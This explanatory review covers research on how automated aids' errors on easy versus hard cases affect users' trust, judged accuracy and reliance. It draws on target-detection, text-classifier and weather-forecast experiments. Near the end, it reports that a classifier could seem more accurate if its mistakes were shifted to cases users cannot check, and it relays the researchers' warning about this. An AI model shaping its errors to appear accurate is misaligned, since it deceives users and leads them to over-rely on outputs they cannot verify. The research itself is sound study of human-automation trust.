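# Machine errors on tasks people find easy, and their effect on trust

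## Easy errors, trust and reliance: the terms and the claim

An automated aid is a machine or program that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a diagnosis and leaves the person to decide what to do with it. All such aids make mistakes, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) have long studied how these mistakes affect people's opinion of an aid. A narrower question is whether the effect depends on which cases the aid gets wrong.

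*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students worked alongside a "contrast detector", a program that searches photographs of open country for soldiers. The students saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for roughly three quarters of a second. About half the slides showed one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged. Such a detector might miss a soldier standing in the open, and later miss one whom hardly anyone could have found. The claim is that the first miss reduces the user's trust more than the second, so if two aids make the same number of errors, people will think worse of the one that fails on easy cases. Target-detection experiments from 2006 supported the claim, while a 2026 experiment with generative AI found no clear effect on use.

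### What makes an error easy

An easy error is a machine's failure on a case that the person judging it could solve with little effort, while a hard error is a failure on a case that people also often get wrong. The usual measure is human difficulty, the share of people who fail the case, regardless of how hard it is for the machine. Human and machine difficulty can differ completely. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that fail to count the letters in a common word but can summarise vast amounts of text.

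A share of people describes a group, whereas trust is one person's attitude. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) looked at a public set of images that people had labelled while rating their own confidence as low, medium or high. In a random sample of ten images, three that people labelled equally well drew very different levels of confidence, and confidence varied widely from person to person on almost every image. An image classifier had low confidence on two images where people had medium to high confidence. The sample is small, and Spitzer and colleagues present it only as groundwork for a planned experiment. But it is clear without more evidence that difficulty varies between people, since an X-ray that a radiologist reads at a glance is hard for almost everyone else. An experimenter who sorts errors by the group average will therefore misclassify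 some of them for some participants, which blurs any difference between easy and hard errors.

People are also more likely to notice an easy error. Someone who plainly saw the soldier knows at once that the detector missed him, whereas someone who saw nothing learns of the miss only if another person supplies the right answer. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews earlier work in which users stopped trusting an aid when they believed they had spotted a signal it missed, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid would outperform them. A fair test of the claim therefore has to equate the errors that people notice, not just the errors that the machine makes. Otherwise, easy errors might damage trust more only because people notice them more often.

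Whether people rely on machines more when a task is hard is a separate question. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which participants could choose whether to use automation. In a warehouse-management task, making the work harder did not change how often they used it. In a task about detecting hostile ships, with four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest level and the hardest. In the third experiment, use depended on how demanding the work felt. These results are about the difficulty of the case in front of the user, while the claim about easy errors is about cases the machine has already got wrong. A person could use the detector for every difficult slide and still trust it less because it missed the soldier in the open.

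### Trust, judged accuracy and reliance

"People lost faith in the system" could mean that they like it less, that they think it is wrong more often, or that they have stopped using it. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004), treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It places trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, judged accuracy, the share of cases a person believes the system gets right, is a belief, and reliance is a behaviour, such as following the system's advice, delegating to it or paying to use it.

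Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, on which people rate their agreement with statements about the system. To measure judged accuracy, they can ask for a number. Dzindolet and colleagues had students estimate, before starting, how many errors the detector would make over the next 200 slides. To measure reliance, they had students choose, after the last slide, whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials. Each correct decision earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose to be paid for their own decisions.

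Those students saw the detector's score and still turned the detector down, so reliance depends on more than judged accuracy. It also depends on more than trust, which Lee and See write "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They list other factors, including workload, too little time to engage the automation, and whether engaging it takes more effort than the benefit justifies.

The order of events can also matter. In the coupon experiments, students saw the detector's verdict only after they had decided. When Dzindolet and colleagues showed the verdict first, they found the opposite problem. The probability of a wrong answer was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, and they interpret this as people relying on it too much. Researchers call these two failures disuse, the rejection of an aid that would have helped, and misuse, reliance on an aid that does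 not warrant it.

Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation or agreement with it. The weighted mean was r = .15, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This implies that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance from person to person. The individual correlations ran from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a study with six participants. In the journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average "quite low".

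Trust may still be relevant to use despite these low correlations. The correlations compare people with one another, and someone who rates an aid more highly than another person does not necessarily use it more. They do not test whether changing the aid itself shifts both trust and reliance. In the studies Patton reviewed that varied an aid's reliability, the two tended to rise together. Easy errors that lower trust may therefore lower reliance too, but an experiment has to measure both to show it.

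### Confidence in doing the task alone

People can usually do a job without an aid, and Dzindolet and colleagues argue that they decide whether to use one by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. They cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Operators tended to use the automatic controls more when they rated the automation higher relative to their own ability, and they rarely changed from automatic to manual control within a session, even after a failure. Patton found something similar in the warehouse task, where the combination of higher trust and lower self-confidence was associated with more use.

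People tend to overrate themselves, which biases the comparison against the machine. They also care about more than accuracy. In one of the coupon experiments, nearly a quarter of the students explained that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, but others wrote that payment should depend on their own work, a reason that improving the detector would not address.

Self-confidence makes it hard to predict how an easy error will affect reliance. Users are most confident, and need the detector least, on slides where the soldier is in plain view. A detector that failed only on those slides could still help with the camouflaged ones, so a sensible user might rate it lower but keep using it there. The same user might instead conclude that a program that cannot find a man standing in a field will be useless at finding one in a bush. The effect on reliance therefore depends on what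 the easy error leads people to expect on the hard slides.

### Signal detection in plain words

In many experiments on automated aids, people decide whether a target is present, such as a soldier, a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour. The terms for the possible outcomes come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. Reporting a target that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target that is absent is a false alarm.

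The theory treats each case as producing some amount of evidence for a target. Cases with a target produce more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap, so no rule gets every case right. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well an observer can tell the two kinds of case apart, measured as the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target, so an observer with a lower criterion is more willing to report one.

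Swanson compared aids that all had a d′ of 2. The textbook version of the model has two bell curves of equal width and a criterion halfway between them. In that version, such an aid is right 84% of the time, which matches the accuracy of the simplest aid in the experiment. Over 200 slides, half of them with a soldier, it makes about 16 misses and 16 false alarms. If the designer lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, the aid tells soldiers from bushes just as well as before, but its user sees about 7 misses and 31 false alarms.

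Designers often make this trade-off on purpose. A missed weapon in airport luggage could do so much harm that accepting many false alarms makes sense. Makers of smoke detectors set them to go off at small amounts of smoke, so people come to regard them as unreliable. An easy error can be either a miss or a false alarm. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, for example, anyone in the kitchen can tell that the alarm is false.

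The person using the aid has a decision criterion too. A user who trusts the detector will need less evidence from their own eyes to report a soldier when it marks a slide "present", and more when it marks the slide "absent". Someone who ignores the detector keeps the same criterion either way, so the size of the shift can measure reliance.

### The perfect automation schema

The older explanation for why people react badly to machine errors starts with their expectations. A schema is a set of expectations that a person brings to something new, and the perfect automation schema is the expectation that machines perform almost flawlessly. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* presents a questionnaire for this schema and distinguishes two proposed components: high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or does not. People who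 hold the schema should lose more trust after an error, because the error contradicts what they believed.

The estimates that Dzindolet and colleagues collected illustrate these high expectations. Students were told that the aid was not perfect, but they still predicted an average of only 14.19 errors in 200 slides (about 93% correct) when the aid was a machine. When it was a previous participant, they predicted 46.17 errors (about 77% correct).

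What happens to trust after an error is less settled. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through a memory task with an automated aid and found that the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. The schema predicts this result, but it would also occur if people gave more weight to failures than to successes whoever was advising them. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with human advisers. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues set up this comparison in a simulated medical X-ray task, presenting the adviser as an AI, an expert or a novice. They note that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for the schema. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define a rival account, in which trust falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way for AI and human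 advisers, but trust in the AI is lower throughout. If this account is right, people do not lose extra trust in machines for falling short of a perfection they did not expect of human experts.

Even if the schema is correct, it predicts only that errors damage trust, not that easy errors damage it more. The students who predicted 14 errors expected some failures, and an aid that missed 14 soldiers in plain view would match their forecast as well as one that missed 14 in heavy camouflage. Another premise is needed to explain why the damage would depend on how easy the failed cases are. Anthis and colleagues based their prediction on surprise, reasoning that people expect a machine to fail on hard cases, so a failure on an easy one leaves them less certain what it will do next. Another possible explanation is that people treat an easy failure as evidence of low ability, as a teacher might with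 a pupil who gets a simple sum wrong.

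## The 2006 target-detection experiments

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in the journal *Human Factors* that tested whether an automated aid's errors on tasks people find easy undermine their trust in it. Participants looked for targets with the aid's help, and the researchers chose which trials the aid got wrong. They also tested whether it matters if the aid misses a target or reports one that is not there.

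In the first experiment, the aid's errors were misses, which occurred only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. The second experiment compared aids that erred only on difficult trials with aids that erred on both difficult and easy ones. It also compared misses with false alarms.

The outcome was similar in both experiments. People whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. Their decision criterion dropped and their overall performance was worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

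The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It also doesn't state how many people took part, how reliable the aids were, what made a trial easy or difficult, or whether participants learned the right answer after each trial. If they didn't, part of the effect could come from easy misses being more noticeable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain the effect this way in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, citing the 2006 experiments.

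### How distrust reached the difficult trials

In the first experiment, the group whose aid made errors on easy trials disagreed with it more on difficult trials than the other group did with an aid that missed difficult targets. This is surprising because the aid with easy errors missed no targets on difficult trials, where people most needed advice. If misses were its only errors, it was right on every difficult trial, and participants were wrong whenever they overruled it there. It would be less surprising if people ignored the aid on the easy trials it kept getting wrong, since they hardly needed it there.

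The shift in the decision criterion suggests how this happened. A participant might see a target in plain view while the aid reports "absent". Some trials later, the display is cluttered, the participant can make out nothing definite, and the aid again reports "absent". The participant remembers the earlier miss, suspects another, and lowers their criterion, so a vague shape is now enough for them to report a target.

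Lowering the criterion works badly when the evidence is weak. Suppose half of the difficult trials contain a target, and a person working without help is right on 60% of the difficult trials. In the standard signal detection model, this person finds 60% of the targets and reports a target on 40% of the empty trials. Lowering their criterion by one standard deviation raises these rates to about 90% and 77%, and reduces their accuracy to 56%. In the first experiment, they could have done far better by repeating the aid's answers.

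Trust and agreement with the aid fell together, so distrust may have caused the disagreement. But seeing the aid fail could also have lowered each separately, and other studies have found weak correlations between trust and use. This uncertainty hardly matters for the practical question, because the experiments measured what people did with the aid as well as how they felt about it.

### Whether the aids made the same number of errors

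People may trust one aid less than another simply because it makes more errors. The abstract does not state whether the first experiment avoided this problem by giving both aids the same number of misses and changing only where they occurred.

The second experiment is harder to interpret, because the aid with easy errors also erred on difficult trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparison aid made 20 errors, all on difficult trials. The researchers could have built the other aid in two ways:

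- They could have split the 20 errors, with 10 on difficult trials and 10 on easy ones. Both aids would then be equally reliable overall, and the one with easy errors would be more accurate on difficult trials. Disagreeing with it more on those trials would be a plain mistake.
- They could have kept the 20 difficult errors and added 10 easy ones. The aid would then be just as accurate as its rival on difficult trials but worse overall, and participants might have trusted it less simply because it was wrong more often.

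Under the second design, the experiment would still show that distrust spreads from one kind of trial to another, since the aid's advice on difficult trials was no worse than the other aid's. It would not show that an error on an easy trial damages trust more than an error on a difficult one, because ten additional errors on difficult trials might have done as much damage.

The aids in the second experiment also differed in how predictable they were. An aid that fails only on difficult trials fails where the user struggles too, so its pattern is easy to learn. An aid that fails on both easy and difficult trials has no such pattern, which may explain some of the lost trust. The first experiment avoids this problem because each aid missed targets on only one kind of trial. It is therefore better evidence about the effect of easiness, while the second experiment is mainly useful for comparing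 misses with false alarms.

A fair comparison also needs the aids' errors to come at similar times in a session. In Sanchez (2006), *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The more recent the system's errors, the less reliable people thought it was and the less they trusted it. People would therefore rate an aid lower on a final questionnaire if its errors on easy tasks came late in the session than if it made the same errors early.

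### Misses and false alarms

Misses and false alarms had similar effects in these experiments, although research on alarms usually finds that they affect people differently. Frequent false alarms lead people to respond slowly or not at all when an alarm sounds, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Frequent misses make people stop trusting the system when it is silent, so they keep checking for themselves.

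Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying the plane, while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In both experiments, the basic two-level alert made 20 errors over 80 aircraft, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alerts but did better at the flying task. Sanchez also found different patterns of reliance for misses and false alarms, which depended on whether the alarm was sounding.

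One likely reason for the difference is that these people had something else to do. A pilot who trusts the alarm can look away from the traffic display while it is silent, so misses and false alarms disrupt the work in different ways. A participant whose only job is to find targets looks at every trial anyway. When the aid is plainly wrong, it may matter little whether its verdict was "present" or "absent", because either way the participant sees that it got a simple case wrong.

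Similar overall effects may also hide different responses to the aid's two verdicts. After a series of false alarms, a user should become more sceptical of "present" than of "absent", and after a series of misses the reverse. An experimenter who adds up all disagreements with the aid, or computes one criterion across all trials, could find the same result in both groups. Ruling this out would require comparing people's responses to each verdict separately, as Sanchez did for periods with and without an alarm.

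### Two aids with ten errors each

An invented example shows why it matters when distrust spreads. A person faces 50 easy and 50 hard trials. Alone, they get 49 of the easy trials and 30 of the hard ones right, 79 in total. Aid A errs only on 10 of the hard trials and Aid B only on 10 of the easy ones, so each aid is right on 90 of the 100 trials.

| What the person does | Correct with aid A | Correct with aid B |
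|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 79 | 79 |
| Follows the aid on every trial | 90 | 90 |
| Decides easy trials alone and follows the aid on hard ones | 89 | 99 |

Dividing the work with aid A gives 49 correct easy trials and 40 correct hard ones, while dividing it with aid B gives 49 and 50. Aid B is the better partner because it makes its errors on easy trials, which the person can do without it, whereas aid A makes its errors on hard trials, where the person is also weak. Yet aid B will look incompetent, and a person who stops using it goes from 99 correct trials to 79.

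A person who only partly stops relying on aid B can still lose its benefit. On the hard trials, the person's own judgement is wrong 20 times and aid B is always right, so the two disagree on those 20. If the person overrules the aid on half of them, they finish with 89 correct, no better than with aid A.

Suppose aid C makes the same 10 errors on hard trials as aid A and another 10 on easy trials, and is therefore right on 80 trials out of 100 instead of 90. A person who decides the easy trials without the aid still gets 89 correct, because the extra errors don't affect those decisions. So even if the aids in the second experiment did differ in their total errors, that alone would not justify ignoring one of them on difficult trials.

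The example depends on some favourable assumptions. The person has to look at every trial and recognise which ones are easy. Someone who wants an aid so that they can stop looking could not correct its errors on easy trials, so for them aid B is no better than aid A. In the example, aid B is also known to be perfect on hard trials, but a real user would have to find that out. If an aid's failures on easy cases did predict failures on hard ones, discarding it could be sensible.

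### Underuse on hard trials without any easy errors

People also make poor use of aids on hard tasks when they haven't seen the aid make errors on easy ones. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Leaving money on the table*, in which 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Task difficulty and aid reliability varied between participants, so those given the hard task did not also do easy trials on which the aid could make obvious errors.

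The researchers compared participants' accuracy with what they could have achieved by making the best possible use of the aid. Participants always fell short, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The loss in accuracy was substantial. Participants may have used the aid more when the task was harder, but they did not increase their use as much as the added difficulty called for.

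The mathematics of best use explains why hard tasks call for such a large change. *Online Supplement 1*, which accompanies the paper, derives the ideal decision criterion for someone who cares equally about getting both kinds of trial right:

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the probability that a target is present given the aid's latest report, and d′ is the person's own ability to tell targets from non-targets. The result, c*, is how far the criterion should move from its neutral position, in standard deviations. A negative value means the person should report a target more readily.

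Suppose that half the trials contain a target and that an aid is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives and however hard the trial. When it reports "present", p is 0.9 and the formula's numerator is about −2.2. The person in the example above is right on 98% of easy trials, a d′ of about 4.1, so they should lower their criterion by about half a standard deviation. On hard trials they are right 60% of the time, a d′ of about 0.5, so they should lower it by more than four standard deviations, a shift so large that they would report a target almost every time the aid did.

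Few people go that far. Earlier research suggests that people move their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but by too little. If the person in the example moved theirs by one standard deviation on every trial, they would be right on 98.4% of easy trials and 83% of hard ones. The best possible figures are 98.9% and 90%, so the same cautious adjustment lowers accuracy by half a percentage point on easy trials and by seven points on hard ones.

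In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but people used a highly reliable aid far less efficiently than a much less reliable one. The formula also accounts for this finding. If we again assume that half the trials contain a target and that the aid's errors are balanced, the ideal shift for a given task is nearly eight times as large with the 96% aid as with the 60% aid. Someone who makes the same small shift with every aid will therefore come close to the ideal with a poor aid but fall well short of it with a good one.

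Another recent experiment seems to make the point more directly, but its results are harder to read. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions while an aid recommended turning left or right. The aid never erred on the easiest problems. The researchers expected people to follow it more as the problems got harder, but found the opposite:

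| Difficulty of the problem | Aid's error rate | How often students followed the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 27% | 73.4% |
| High | 41% | 64.3% |

These students never saw the aid make an easy error, yet they still followed it least on the hard problems. But the aid was also least accurate on those problems. It was right on about 59% of them, so following it 64% of the time is not obviously too little. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, and so trusted it less. If so, their distrust was at least partly justified. *Leaving money on the table* is stronger evidence of underuse because it compares people's performance with the best they could have done.

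A good aid can still help on hard tasks. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with no aid, with an aid that was 82% accurate, or with one that was right only half the time. The aids helped with the shapes that were difficult to classify. In a second experiment, which mixed aids of different reliability at random, the aids' reliability affected the students' performance less. An aid whose accuracy varies with the type of case poses a similar difficulty, because its user has to keep track of more than one level of reliability at once. That may be partly why people who come to distrust an aid on easy trials also distrust it on hard ones.

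The main result of the 2006 experiments was that the group whose aid made easy errors disagreed with it more than the other group did. A general tendency to underuse aids cannot explain this difference, because both groups worked with an aid on difficult trials and the tendency would have affected both. But given that tendency, easy errors probably did not cause all of the first group's disagreement. Easy errors are still a serious problem, because they move people further from the aid's advice on difficult trials, where people already use aids too little and each further step away does considerable harm.

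### Telling people where an aid fails

Madhavan and colleagues suggested telling operators an aid's specific limits, so that they could better judge when it was more accurate than they were. For aid B, this would mean telling the user that it sometimes misses targets in plain view but has made no errors on hidden ones. The user could then treat a missed easy target as a known quirk.

The ship experiments give this idea mixed support. Half the students in the experiment described above saw the aid's confidence next to each recommendation, and the confidence was lower on harder problems. These students followed the aid 75% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw no confidence rating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ratings were not very informative, because they ranged only from 65% to 80% while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. A student who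 believed the ratings would have underestimated the aid most on the problems where it was always right.

An explanation given before the task may have worked better. In an earlier version of the ship task, students followed the aid's correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. Turning left went against the navigation rules they had learned. Pharmer and colleagues then built those rules into the aid's calculations and told a new group of 72 students that they had done so. This group followed the correct left-turn advice 61% of the time. These were separate experiments, and the aid had changed along with the instructions, so the explanation may not account for the whole increase.

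## Judged accuracy when the number of errors is the same

If nobody tells users the right answers, they will notice more of an aid's easy errors than its hard ones, and this alone could produce the difference in trust that the 2006 experiments found. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 soldiers in 200 slides, the first missing only soldiers in plain view and the second only camouflaged ones. A user who spots every soldier in plain view and 3 in 10 of the camouflaged ones will count 10 misses by the first detector and 3 by the second. They will think the first is right 95% of the time and the second 98.5%, and will probably trust the second more, even if they have no opinion about what an easy error means.

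Users can also mistake a correct answer for an error when the case is hard. If a detector correctly marks a camouflaged soldier whom the user cannot see, the user may think the detection is a false alarm. Users therefore miss some real errors and count some correct answers as errors, and both problems get worse as the cases get harder.

### Eight mistakes about laptops and jackets

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, made up the output of five text classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to compare equal numbers of easy and hard errors. The text came from an existing collection of people's descriptions of a laptop or jacket they wanted to buy. The researchers knew which product each writer meant, even when a sentence contained few clues.

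They picked 129 sentences and asked 54 crowd workers to sort them into laptops and jackets, with at least ten workers judging each sentence. From the results they formed three sets:

- Every worker sorted the easy sentences correctly. One of these asked for lots of pockets and a hood.
- About 70–80% of workers sorted the difficult sentences correctly. One asked for something easy to clean and store, and the writer meant a jacket.
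- Only about 40–60% sorted the "impossible" sentences correctly, which is no better than guessing. An example is "I am going to buy a new cheap one", which described a laptop.

The three sets did not differ significantly in sentence length or share of content words, so neither is likely to explain the results.

The main experiment had 225 participants, 45 for each of five classifiers. Each participant read 30 sentences in random order, saw the classifier's label for each, and judged whether it was correct. Three classifiers labelled the same mixture of ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. They differed only in which of the three sets contained their mistakes. Each made eight mistakes, divided equally between laptops and jackets, and so was 73% accurate. A fourth classifier made no mistakes on the same mixture, and a fifth made none on 30 easy sentences.

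Participants received no feedback and were not told whether a person or a program had chosen the labels. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels were right.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Labels participants agreed with | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mistakes on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Eight mistakes on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Eight mistakes on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
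| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Judged accuracy differed significantly between all three classifiers that made mistakes. Moving the eight mistakes from difficult sentences to easy ones lowered judged accuracy by seven percentage points, or about two sentences in 30. Based on the published means and standard deviations, this gap was half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The gap between easy and impossible sentences was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large.

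Participants also rated the classifier's performance from 1 ("very poor") to 7 ("excellent"), which is closer to a measure of trust. The average rating was 5.29 when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 5.49 when they were on difficult ones and 5.87 when they were on impossible ones. The difference between easy and difficult sentences was not significant. So the experiment is good evidence that errors on easy sentences lower judged accuracy, but much weaker evidence that they lower people's general opinion of a system.

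### How many of the mistakes participants noticed

Papenmeier and colleagues equalised the number of mistakes but did not intend to equalise how visible they were. They predicted the result because they expected people to notice fewer mistakes on harder sentences. When eight of the ten easy labels were wrong, participants rejected an average of 7.9 of the ten, so they must have caught nearly every mistake. When the eight mistakes fell on difficult sentences, participants rejected an average of only 4.2 of those ten labels, so they caught at most about half of the mistakes. On impossible sentences they rejected only 3.3, so they caught at most about two-fifths.

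Some participants said they accepted a label whenever they were unsure. One who had rejected some labels described the verdict as "just my opinion and not definitely incorrect". That description fits the impossible sentences, where the label was wrong only because the writer had something else in mind.

Easy errors did not appear to lower judged accuracy beyond the effect of being noticed. Participants who saw them rejected about 10.8 of the 30 labels and later estimated that about 10.2 had been wrong, so they did not judge the classifier to be less accurate than their own yes-or-no answers implied. In the other four groups, participants' estimates of the number of errors were one or two higher than the number of labels they had rejected. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people accepted some labels while doubting them, and remembered the doubt when they made their estimate.

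The five classifiers also rank in the same order by agreement as by judged accuracy. These are group averages, and nobody has tested the comparison statistically, but they give no reason to think that an easy error counted for more than any other error participants noticed. The whole difference in judged accuracy could be due to how noticeable the errors were.

Participants thought the classifier that made easy errors had made about ten errors, when it had made eight. Their rejection of correct labels helps explain this. They rejected about three correct labels on the difficult and impossible sentences, so they did not need to exaggerate the easy errors to reach ten. They also rejected correct labels from the classifier that made no mistakes on the mixed sentences. They judged it to be right only 82% of the time, four points above the classifier that made eight mistakes on impossible sentences.

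The agreement figures do not repeat the 2006 result, in which people whose aid made easy errors disagreed with it more on difficult trials. Here, participants who had seen eight easy errors agreed with 91% of the labels on difficult sentences, all of which were correct. Participants whose classifier made its mistakes on impossible sentences agreed with 90% of the same labels. Although the easy errors were obvious, they did not make participants distrust the labels on difficult sentences.

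The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in this experiment checked labels and tended to accept them when unsure. The 2006 participants looked for targets themselves, using the aid's advice as one source of evidence. The labels also had no stated source, so participants had no particular machine to lose trust in. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with the source named as a person or a machine.

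The results also imply that a company could raise its classifier's judged accuracy from 66% to 78% without correcting any mistakes, by moving them to cases that users cannot check. Papenmeier and colleagues propose measuring how much each mistake lowers judged accuracy, but warn that training a system to look accurate could deceive users and make them rely on it too much. The warning is justified because users can correct errors on easy cases themselves but will probably act on errors they cannot see.

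### Making errors equally visible

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how well people estimate a decision aid's reliability when their exposure to it and the salience of its errors vary. If the visibility of errors affects judgments of reliability, more salient errors should lower people's estimates even when the number of errors is the same. Longer exposure would not necessarily correct their estimates, because a user who cannot detect a certain kind of error will keep missing it.

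*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two kinds of error have different effects when they are equally noticeable. In the study, 68 people monitored simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Some versions of the aid tended to miss collisions, and others tended to give false alarms. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the alerts of an aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the absence of alerts from one that tended to give false alarms.

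The experiment did not compare easy errors with hard ones, so it cannot show whether easy errors damage trust more. But it shows that researchers can match errors for visibility, and that equal losses of trust can come with different behaviour. A test of easy errors would therefore have to measure both trust and behaviour. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

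### Excusable and inexcusable errors

Even when people notice every error, they may forgive some more readily than others. A forecaster whose snowfall prediction is wrong has an excuse if the weather shifted unexpectedly, but not if they had the right data and added it up wrongly. Errors on easy tasks may be damaging because they seem inexcusable. A researcher can test this by changing only the cause of an error, without varying the difficulty of the task.

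*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, came close to this test in two experiments with 208 and 163 students. The analysis excluded six students from the first experiment and two from the second because they made the right decision no more than half the time. The students advised an imaginary school that was supposed to close if at least six inches of snow fell. They saw an automated forecast, rated their trust in it, decided whether the school should close, and then learned how much snow had fallen. A note also told them whether the forecast had pointed to the right decision, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that it had failed.

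Each student worked through two blocks of ten forecasts, and each block came from a different fictional weather service. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 90% of the time for some students and 70% for others. Students saw only the forecast in one block, and in the other they also saw raw data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction.

The two experiments differed only in these raw data. In the first, the data always matched the forecast, so when the forecast was wrong, the weather had been hard to predict. In the second, the data matched the snow that later fell, so a wrong forecast meant the program had miscalculated. A student who understood the data could in principle spot that error before deciding.

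The students noticed similar numbers of errors in both experiments. Those with 70% reliable forecasts remembered error rates of about 32% in each, close to the true 30%. Those with 90% reliable forecasts overestimated the true rate of 10%, putting it at 16% on average in the first experiment and 18% in the second. A simple explanation is that a guess about a 10% error rate can be at most ten points too low but can be much too high, which pulls the average up. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this kind of misjudgement to the perfect automation schema, but that would not explain why the students judged the 70% reliable forecasts so accurately.

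Excusable errors did not clearly reduce trust less than inexcusable ones. The experiments did not differ significantly in the ratings students gave during the trials, how often students followed the forecasts, or how often they made the right decision. Only the trust rating at the end of each block differed, and it was lower in the second experiment, where the errors were miscalculations (p = .04). Short compared the experiments on five measures. If these were independent and none truly differed, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 23%.

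The pattern within that one result also counts against the idea that students were punishing inexcusable errors. The difference tended to come from the blocks without raw data, although this tendency was not significant. In those blocks the two experiments were identical, and students could not tell a miscalculation from an unlucky forecast. If they had been reacting to the cause of the errors, the difference should have appeared when they could see the data.

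In the second experiment, students given 70% reliable forecasts reported more trust at the end when they saw the raw data, by about 0.45 points on a six-point scale, but they followed the forecasts less often. Short suggests that they may have trusted the data more and the forecasts less. If so, the ratings combine trust in the data with trust in the forecasts and are a poor measure of how students felt about the miscalculations.

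Many students may not have recognised the miscalculations, in which case they could not have held them against the program. The raw data did not significantly improve their decisions in the second experiment, although anyone who read the data perfectly could have caught the errors. Some students found the data confusing. The instructions did not explain how to turn the four indicators into inches of snow, and the ranges overlapped. Two indicators pointing to heavy snow meant four to six inches, which fits both a forecast of six inches and a snowfall of four.

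Comparing two separate experiments is also weaker than comparing groups within one. Short did not randomly assign students to the first or second experiment, so the groups may have differed in their initial trust or in how carefully they worked. A better design would randomly assign people to one of two groups, then tell one group after each error that the weather had changed unexpectedly and the other that the program had miscalculated.

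Every misleading forecast in both experiments was also a close call, within two inches of the closing threshold, where students already trusted forecasts less and followed them less often. No student saw a forecast of one inch followed by nine inches of snow, which would have been much harder to excuse. The students began with considerable trust in weather forecasts, and most people know that forecasts are sometimes wrong. The experiments therefore cannot rule out a larger penalty for an obviously incompetent error.

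### Separating noticing from judging

Short describes a model in which a person has to notice an aid's error, interpret it, and then act on it. Visibility affects whether people notice an error, while the idea that easy errors do extra damage is about how people interpret them. The laptop and jacket experiment did not separate these two steps, and noticing alone is enough to explain its results.

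If participants in the 2006 experiments did not learn the right answers, the fact that easy errors are easier to notice could even explain why they disagreed with the aid more on difficult trials. They could have applied one low estimate of its accuracy to every trial, without concluding that an easy error reveals low ability. If they did learn the right answers, differences in noticing explain much less, and the results are stronger evidence that people interpret easy errors differently.

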